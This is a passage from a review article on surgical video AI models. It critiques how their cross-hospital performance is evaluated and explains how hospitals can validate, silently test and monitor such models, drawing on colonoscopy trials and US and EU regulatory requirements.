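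Some of the fine-tuning also seems to have failed. On one cataract dataset, all seven models scored exactly 15.69%, which would happen if each gave the same answer every time. Some test sets are tiny. The colonoscopy scores are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that there were 15 test clips. SurgRec's 20-point gain there would then amount to three clips.

SurgVISTA provides better evidence that variety helps. Its developers pretrained it on five collections, each containing the previous one plus more videos. The first two contained only gallbladder operations, and performance on hysterectomy fell slightly from the first to the second, then rose with the third, which added other operations, including hysterectomies. Accuracy on liver surgery rose by 3.4 points from the first collection to the fourth, although none of the four included a liver operation. The collections grew in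 size as well as variety, but the hysterectomy result suggests that adding more videos of the same operation is not enough.

ZEN was trained to imitate two other models, one pretrained on surgical images and the other on surgical videos paired with narration. With its main network frozen and only the added task-specific parts trained, it averaged 0.579, still higher than every fully fine-tuned competing model. However, its mAP for assessing the CVS was barely higher than that of PeskaVLP, one of the models it was trained to imitate (0.386 versus 0.382).

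All of LapaFM's pretraining videos came from one camera system, used at five hospitals, so its high score on Cholec80 cannot come from pretraining on many camera systems. The score is also surprising because Zhu and colleagues describe adding only a simple classifier to the frozen network, with no temporal model, yet they report higher accuracy than specialised systems that use the order of events.

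### What "out of domain" means

SurgVISTA's developers call a dataset "out of domain" if its type of operation is absent from the pretraining videos. One such dataset, ESD57, shows surgeons removing growths from the lining of the gut through a flexible scope. The developers fine-tuned SurgVISTA on 39 labelled operations from ESD57 and tested it on 12 others. It was 2.8 points more accurate than VideoMAE after the same fine-tuning. This shows that surgical pretraining is a better starting point for learning a new operation, but not that a finished model works at an unseen hospital, because the fine-tuning and test operations came from the same dataset.

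ZEN's "external" tests have the same limitation. AutoLaparo, a hysterectomy dataset, was absent from pretraining, but the developers used 10 of its 21 videos for training, 5 for validation and only 6 for testing. Another dataset absent from pretraining contains liver operations from Samsung Medical Center in Seoul, the developers' own institution, which had also supplied 100 liver operations for pretraining.

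Zhu and colleagues describe a "prospective validation" of LapaFM on 300 polyp images from 115 patients at one hospital. They used 100 images for training and 200 for testing. They describe the split only in terms of images, so the same patient could appear in both sets. Even after training on images from this hospital, LapaFM distinguished between two kinds of polyp with an AUC of only 0.69.

These experiments mainly support the more modest claim that a hospital may need to label fewer operations. ZEN remained competitive with other pretrained models when its developers used only one to five labelled videos. With a tenth of the usual training images, LapaFM still had a Dice score of at least 0.847 for instruments in two robotic datasets.

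To learn whether pretraining also reduces the drop in performance between hospitals, researchers would have to fine-tune several pretrained models on one hospital's videos and test them, unchanged, on another's. The gastric bypass videos from Bern and Strasbourg would suit this test. ZEN's developers instead pooled the two hospitals' videos, and SurgVISTA's used all 140 videos for pretraining.

### Surg-R1 at several hospitals

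Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surg-R1*, tested a finished model at other hospitals. They started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model for images and text, and fine-tuned it on 2.8 million labelled frames from public surgical datasets. They then trained it to write out its reasoning, first identifying objects, then describing how instruments and tissue interact, and finally judging the wider context, such as the phase of the operation. GPT-5.1 wrote the first examples of this reasoning, given the correct answers. A later stage used reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers, so most of the training needed only ordinary labels.

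The researchers tested Surg-R1 without further training on 6,145 frames from five institutions. The table shows its accuracy on gallbladder surgery.

| Task | Test data | Hospital in the listed training data? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase | Cholec80 | Yes | 80.9% |
| Phase | "External" Strasbourg data | Yes | 79.8% |
| Phase | Renji Hospital | No | 57.7% |
| CVS criteria | West China Hospital | No | 92.5% |
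| CVS criteria | Nanfang Hospital | No | 87.4% |

Surg-R1 had trained on data from Strasbourg, which supplied Cholec80 and half of the gastric bypass data. The other three hospitals were probably unseen, since none of the listed training datasets comes from them, although the paper also mentions labels for stomach-reduction surgery without naming their source. Phase accuracy was about the same on the two Strasbourg datasets but 22 points lower at Renji. Different labelling could account for some of that loss. Surg-R1's 36.9-point lead over a rival surgical model at Renji, which Jiang and colleagues emphasise, shows only that the rival did much worse.

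The CVS results look better than they are because the figures of 92.5% and 87.4% are averages over separate judgments of the three criteria, not the share of frames in which all three were judged correctly. At Nanfang, accuracy on the third criterion was 75.9%, so Surg-R1 judged all three correctly in at most 75.9% of frames. The Nanfang scores are all consistent with a test set of only 29 frames. If that was its size, Surg-R1 made 76 correct judgments out of 87, and Llama 4 Scout, a general model with no added surgical training, made 71.

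At West China Hospital, four other models all scored exactly 84.34% on the first criterion, probably by always giving the same answer. Surg-R1 scored only slightly higher, at 84.82%. On the third criterion, Surg-R1 scored 94.7% and another model scored 100%. That model did no better than a constant answer on the first criterion and was only 53% accurate on the second, so the correct answer for the third may have been the same in every frame.

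### SAM2 and SAM3 after surgical training

SAM2 and SAM3 do not need a fixed list of instruments and organs, which avoids one obstacle to transfer. The user marks an object in the first frame, giving the model its starting location, so the task is easier than finding and naming the object automatically.

*SurgSLOT* divides 16 surgical datasets, covering six types of operation, between training and testing these models. Every test set comes from a data source that was not used in training. The *SurgSLOT* method adds a lasting description of the marked object to the original models, so that they can recognise the object after a long absence. It also stores only frames that match this description. Without this restriction, a model might outline a similar instrument by mistake, store that frame, and keep following the wrong instrument. The scores below are averages of overlap and outline accuracy,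 from 0 to 100.

| Original model | Ordinary surgical fine-tuning | With SurgSLOT's additions |
|---|---|---|
| SAM2 | 75.9 | 81.0 |
| SAM3 | 77.5 | 82.8 |

The gains of about 5 points come from the additions to ordinary fine-tuning, so they do not measure the benefit of surgical fine-tuning itself. In Ding and colleagues' robot replays, fine-tuning on other surgical data made SAM2 worse in every condition except low light. The SurgSLOT training data are much more varied, which may help. However, several public datasets come from Strasbourg, so a new data source is not always a new hospital.

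### What general models recognise

General models that process images and text are trained on far more data than any surgical model, though little of it shows surgery. SurgKnowBench, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, tests what such models recognise without surgical training. It contains 376,602 samples from seven types of operation.

The 17 models did poorly even on basic tasks. The best model had a macro F1 of 26.1% for detecting instruments, while always giving the most common answer scored 13.5%. No model correctly named the instrument, its action and the tissue together in more than 5% of cases. Some models marked critical view of safety (CVS) criteria as met when experts had judged them unmet, and scored below random guessing. Larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones in the same family, and the three medical models had no consistent advantage.

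Zhang and colleagues then gave models two tools to use on 952 cases that models had got wrong. One tool used SAM2 to outline regions of the image, and the other searched 74,315 items from textbooks, guidelines, narrated videos and case records. Instrument detection improved for 15 of 16 models. Some improvement would be expected on cases chosen because models had failed on them, but five models also did better with the tools than without them in a direct comparison.

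The tools sometimes made the answers worse, and access to surgical knowledge evidently does not make up for failing to recognise what is in the image. In CVS cases, text from guidelines could make a model change a correct visual judgment. GPT-4o-mini's recall for "hold", the most common action, fell from 76% to 7%. With the tools, the best score for recognising actions was 27.6%, below the 30% from always choosing the most common action.

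Larger commercial models did better in tests by Jiang and colleagues. On Cholec80, GPT-5.1 named the phase correctly in 49.7% of frames and Gemini 3 Pro in 52.4%. Surg-R1 reached 80.9%, but it had been trained on other Cholec80 videos. Both commercial models date from late 2025, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from sending the videos from other hospitals to the commercial models, so they could not test how well these models transfer.

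### Overlap, reused datasets and conflicting scores

Fifteen of SurgRec's 16 test datasets also supplied pretraining videos, and Lu and colleagues do not state that they withheld the test videos. Pretraining on a test video does not expose the network to its labels, so it probably inflates test scores less than randomly splitting labelled frames between training and test sets. But the network can still adapt its features to the test patients and cameras, which it could not do for future patients at a new hospital.

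The pretraining data for ZEN and SurgVISTA excluded the videos used to test each model. SurgVISTA's evaluation also left out five videos from the Cholec80 test set because the same operations might appear in the pretraining data under another dataset's name. SurgVISTA's accuracy of 91.5% is therefore based on 35 test videos, while LapaFM's 93.1% is based on the usual 40.

The evidence is less varied than the number of test datasets suggests. ZEN's benchmark includes Cholec80, CholecT50, Cholec80-CVS and CholecSeg8k, which mostly show the same operations, recorded in Strasbourg, with different labels. All four pretraining papers also use AutoLaparo, which has only 21 operations. When developers reuse the same datasets, they can choose methods that happen to suit those datasets. For example, ZEN's developers compared five pretraining methods and chose the one that did best on most of the benchmark's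 tasks, then used the same benchmark to compare ZEN with other models.

Papers also report very different scores for the same rival model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 30% on Cholec80 phase recognition in tests by Jiang and colleagues, but 19% to 21% in tests by Lu and colleagues, depending on how the question was worded. Zhu and colleagues report about 63% accuracy on Cholec80 for SurgeNetXL, whereas the closely related SurgeNet had the second-best average in ZEN's tests. ZEN's developers added a temporal network to every model for phase recognition, which could explain part of the difference.

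If developers test a rival model themselves and beat it by a few points, the result is therefore weak evidence, because the choice of test frames, question wording or added components can change the rival's score by more than that. Organisers of a competition like the SAGES challenge could avoid this problem by running every team's finished model on the same videos from unseen hospitals.

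## Introducing and monitoring a model in a new hospital

A model that has passed external validation can still do worse at a new hospital, so each hospital has to test it on its own operations. The hospital can first compare its equipment and cases with those in the validation data, then run the unchanged model without showing surgeons the output. If the model meets preset standards, the hospital can introduce it under supervision and keep checking its performance.

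Few surgical models have reached the later stages. Cosma and colleagues examined 39 reports on AI for gallbladder anatomy and safety. Twenty-four stopped at offline or internal testing, six showed that a system could run in the operating room, and one followed a system after its introduction. None showed a reduction in bile duct injuries. The best evidence on adoption comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen.

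### Comparing local conditions with the validation data

The hospital needs the vendor's results broken down by test hospital, camera system, type of operation and level of difficulty, and the vendor's rules for excluding operations. It can then list the same details for its own practice, including the enhancement setting on each video processor. It also has to compare definitions, because a vendor's "clipping" phase may not start where local surgeons would start it.

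A mismatch shows which operations the local test must include, though it does not prove that the model will fail. For example, if most local patients have inflamed gallbladders and the vendor tested mainly elective cases, the vendor's average score is a poor guide to local performance. The hospital then needs enough inflamed cases in its test to score them separately.

### Testing silently

In a silent test, the model processes consecutive operations live and stores its output without showing it to anyone in the operating room. Surgeons later label the videos without knowing what the model predicted. Because no operations are skipped, the test includes the conversions, bailouts and poor recordings that many published tests exclude.

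A live test can also reveal problems that don't show up in stored videos, such as delays or a lost video signal. Reinke and colleagues give the example of Google Health's system for detecting diabetic eye disease, which was highly accurate on stored images but less usable in real clinics because of the conditions in which pictures were taken there. The results should therefore include operations in which the model produced no output.

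The hospital should set its pass marks before it sees any results, or it may be tempted to accept whatever score the model achieves. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) gives device manufacturers similar advice. If the model fails and the hospital fine-tunes it or changes a threshold, the hospital needs to test the new version on further operations.

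### How many operations

Suppose a model's accuracy varies between operations with a standard deviation s of 13.2 percentage points, about as much as phase F1 did in Bern's gastric bypass videos. For n operations, the 95% margin of error of the average is

1.96 × s / √n

With 20 operations, the margin is 1.96 × 13.2 / 4.47, or about 6 points either way. A margin of 3 points requires n = (1.96 × 13.2 / 3)², or about 75 operations. Halving the margin takes about four times as many operations, and labelling more frames from the same operations hardly reduces it.

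The margin also affects whether a good model passes. For example, a hospital might require the whole interval to lie above 80% when the model's true accuracy is 85%.

| Operations | Margin of error | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.8 points | 40% |
| 40 | 4.1 points | 67% |
| 75 | 3.0 points | 91% |
| 150 | 2.1 points | Over 99% |

A hospital with six suitable operations a week would need about three months to reach 75.

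Measuring rare but dangerous errors requires larger samples. If surgeons achieve the CVS as often as in Tel Aviv, only about 20 of 75 operations will lack it. Even if the model wrongly confirms the CVS in none of those 20, its true rate of wrong confirmations could be as high as 14%. A hospital could add more operations without the CVS from its archive, but should report them separately because they would not reflect the local case mix.

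### Flagging unfamiliar input

Software can also try to recognise when a video is unlike the model's training or test data. There are three common signals.

*Feature distance* measures how far a frame's features lie from those of familiar frames. If μ is the average feature vector of the familiar frames and Σ describes how their features vary together, a new frame with features z has the distance

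d = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

With a single feature, the distance is the number of standard deviations between a frame's value and the average. If the feature averages 4 with a standard deviation of 1, a frame with a value of 9 has a distance of 5. The software could raise an alarm when a frame's distance exceeds that of 99% of familiar frames.

*Disagreement between models* is measured across several networks trained from different random starts. If three networks give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 that a CVS criterion is met, the software can withhold a verdict. However, networks trained on the same data may learn the same shortcut and then agree on the same wrong answer.

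*Calibrated confidence* uses the model's own probabilities. Developers can correct an overconfident network by dividing its raw scores by a number above 1, chosen using labelled data. That correction may no longer fit after the data change, which is when the hospital most needs a warning.

None of these signals can reveal that two hospitals define a phase differently, because the images may look entirely familiar. That takes local labels.

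The evidence that the signals catch real errors in surgery is mostly indirect and gives reasons for caution. Confidence was not the best guide to correct labels in the LaST experiments, and the most accurate team in the SAGES competition ranked ninth for calibration.

The endoscopy studies also show that a new enhancement setting can change what a confidence score means, so a cut-off chosen for one setting may not suit another. One of Park and colleagues' networks worked just as well on a system whose pictures looked different, so an alarm based on image appearance could go off when nothing is wrong.

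A direct test would measure how many of the model's errors the alarm catches at an unseen hospital. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 predictions and the alarm flags 100 predictions. Random flags would catch about 10 errors, so an alarm that caught 50 would be useful, though it would still miss half.

### Supervised use and the colonoscopy trials

If the model passes the silent test, a few surgeons can start to see its output while they continue all their usual checks. The hospital can then measure how people behave when they have the model's help, which it could not do during the silent test.

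Colonoscopy studies usually measure the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that may become cancer. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* describes a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which AI software raised this rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, which covers 48 trials, reports relative increases of 15% to 26% for three commercial systems.

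Trials in everyday practice have often found no such gain. In *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, Lux, Saßmannshausen and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned patients at five German practices to colonoscopy with or without detection software. Among the 914 patients analysed, the adenoma detection rate was 34.5% with the software and 32.9% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is −4.5 to 7.7 points, so a moderate benefit remains possible. The researchers designed the trial to detect a 9-point gain, and estimate that detecting an effect as small as the one they observed would take over 6,000 patients per group. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* found rates of 38.4% with detection software and 37.7% without it at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada.

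One possible explanation is image shift, in which the software misses polyps because local equipment or bowel preparation makes them look different. Another is that the software works but doctors respond to it in ways that cancel the benefit. A hospital could distinguish the two by using recordings to measure how often the software detects polyps and how doctors respond when it does.

| Measurement | If image shift is the cause | If user behaviour is the cause |
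|---|---|---|
| Share of visible polyps that the software marks | Lower than in validation | About the same |
| Share of correct marks that doctors act on | About the same | May be lower |
| Share of the bowel lining that doctors bring into view | About the same | May be lower |

The German practices used four processor models from Olympus, Pentax and Karl Storz, so image shift is possible. But Lux and colleagues had designed their software for several processors, and in an earlier benchmark it performed about as well as commercial systems. Comparing the software's benefit across processors would test this more directly, but the groups of 106 to 372 patients are far too small.

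The community trial that Reinke and colleagues cite involved 769 patients at four US centres. Doctors found 0.73 adenomas per colonoscopy with the software and 0.67 without, a difference that could easily be chance. But they found 0.90 polyps that were neither adenomas nor serrated growths (another kind that can become cancer) with the software, compared with 0.51 without. The software evidently drew attention to polyps, but mostly to unimportant ones. MDedge's *AI-assisted colonoscopy doesn’t always improve adenoma detection* reports that it had marked 90% of the frames with polyps on separate data. It therefore probably didn't fail to recognise polyps altogether, but it could still have missed subtle adenomas at these centres.

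*Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance* (Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues, 2023) studied a simple introduction of GI Genius, a commercial system, at Stanford with standard training. The adenoma detection rate was 41.8% before the software was introduced and 40.1% with it, and a comparison with five other units found no significant effect. Lack of use cannot explain the result, because doctors used the software in 97% of eligible examinations. The researchers suggest that doctors may have dismissed correct marks, ignored suspicious growths that the software did not mark, or unconsciously examined the bowel less thoroughly because they trusted the software, but the study did not measure these behaviours directly. The researchers also point out that doctors in the earlier trials knew the hypothesis and may have searched more carefully when using the software.

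*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that the user matters. This Norwegian study followed 13 doctors, all using Olympus equipment, over 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used GI Genius. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software. Among the six experienced ones, it went from 28.3% to 26.7%, which could be chance. Image shift alone would not readily explain why the same software helped one group and not the other. The study was not randomised and the two groups saw somewhat different patients, so the contrast is not conclusive. After the software was removed, neither group did significantly worse than before they had used it.

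Some hospitals may have less to gain from a model. *Late‐breaking trials in IBD* describes a trial of 1,373 people in which doctors already found adenomas in 53.9% of examinations without software, and in 54.7% with it. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that in Taiwan, software significantly increased detection only among people with a positive stool test, and that the increase came mainly from very small adenomas. A surgical model could likewise be accurate but add little if local surgeons already avoid the error it is meant to prevent.

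### Monitoring and new checks

Hospitals can monitor every operation using measures that need no labelling, such as lost video, delays, feature distance, the time assigned to each phase and the share of "CVS achieved" verdicts. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to investigate, but it could reflect a real change in surgery. To learn whether accuracy has fallen, hospitals have to keep labelling a random sample.

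With five labelled operations a month, each month's average has a margin of error of nearly 12 points, so looking at months separately would reveal only a collapse. A *cumulative sum chart* combines the evidence over time. Suppose the model was 85% accurate in the silent test, and the hospital wants to detect a fall of 10 points. After each labelled operation, it updates a running total C:

new C = max(0, old C + 80 − accuracy of this operation)

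Good operations lower the total towards zero, and a series of poor ones raises it. With the same standard deviation of 13.2 points and an alarm set at a total of 53, the chart would detect a fall to 75% after about ten labelled operations on average, or two months. It would give a false alarm about once in 160 operations. These figures assume that accuracy follows a bell curve, so the hospital should adjust the alarm level if a few operations score far below the rest.

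Some changes call for a new check at once:

| Change | What it may affect | New check |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, firmware or enhancement setting | Every frame, and the best threshold | Silent test on new operations |
| New instruments | Instrument recognition, and phases identified by instruments | Separate results for operations that use them |
| New surgical technique | Order and length of phases | Results for each phase |
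| Different case mix | Difficulty, and how far to trust a verdict | Results by severity, with precision recalculated |
| New version of the model | Anything | Rerun on stored local videos, then a short silent test |

Stored videos are especially useful after a model update, because both versions can process the same operations. They are less useful after a camera change, because they all come from the old camera. If the hospital compares 20 operations from the new camera with 75 from the old one, the margin of error for the difference is about 6.5 points, so a smaller drop in performance could go unnoticed. If only an enhancement setting has changed, the hospital may be able to convert stored frames to the new setting, as Jong and colleagues did.

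### Requirements in the United States and the European Union

Reinke and colleagues report that the FDA has authorised over 1,000 AI devices since 2017, but only six through its panel for general and plastic surgery. Much of the agency's published material on testing and monitoring such devices is advice. In its 2025 draft guidance, the FDA recommends that test data generally come from hospitals that did not supply development data, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. It also recommends reporting results separately by site, patient group and equipment, including camera brand. These subgroups need not be large enough for firm conclusions unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about them. A vendor's results for a hospital's camera may therefore be based on only a handful of patients.

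The FDA's draft guidance advises manufacturers to monitor changes in patients, input data and users' behaviour after sale. However, the FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan for devices that reach the market by showing equivalence to an existing device. It can require one for a new type of device or as a condition of approval for a high-risk device. All manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. The final guidance is on the lower-priority list of an FDA agenda. AI and surgical robots are among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

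The Federal Register (2023) sets out binding rules for software that detects growths in the gut. Manufacturers must test the algorithm alone and in clinical use, measure any video delay, and show that doctors can use the device safely. The label must give compatibility information, summarise the test results and warn against overreliance. The rules do not specify a minimum number of test hospitals or a monitoring plan, and they do not cover surgical video models.

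The FDA's final guidance on planned updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that manufacturers describe the changes they intend to make, how they will develop and test them, and what effects they expect. Once the agency has reviewed the plan as part of a successful application, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. Hospitals should therefore ask vendors to announce every update so that they can repeat their local checks.

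In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to provide clinical evidence and monitor their devices after sale. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices. Test data must be sufficiently representative for the intended purpose and take account of the setting where people will use the system. Providers must also monitor performance after sale. They do not need a new assessment for changes that they planned and documented in the original one.

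These additional duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that an amending regulation postponing them has been in force since 27 July 2026. The new date for products covered by sector laws, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS (*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*). The duties could change before then, because a European Commission proposal from December 2025 would make medical device law the main framework for these products (Taylor Wessing, *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, 2026).
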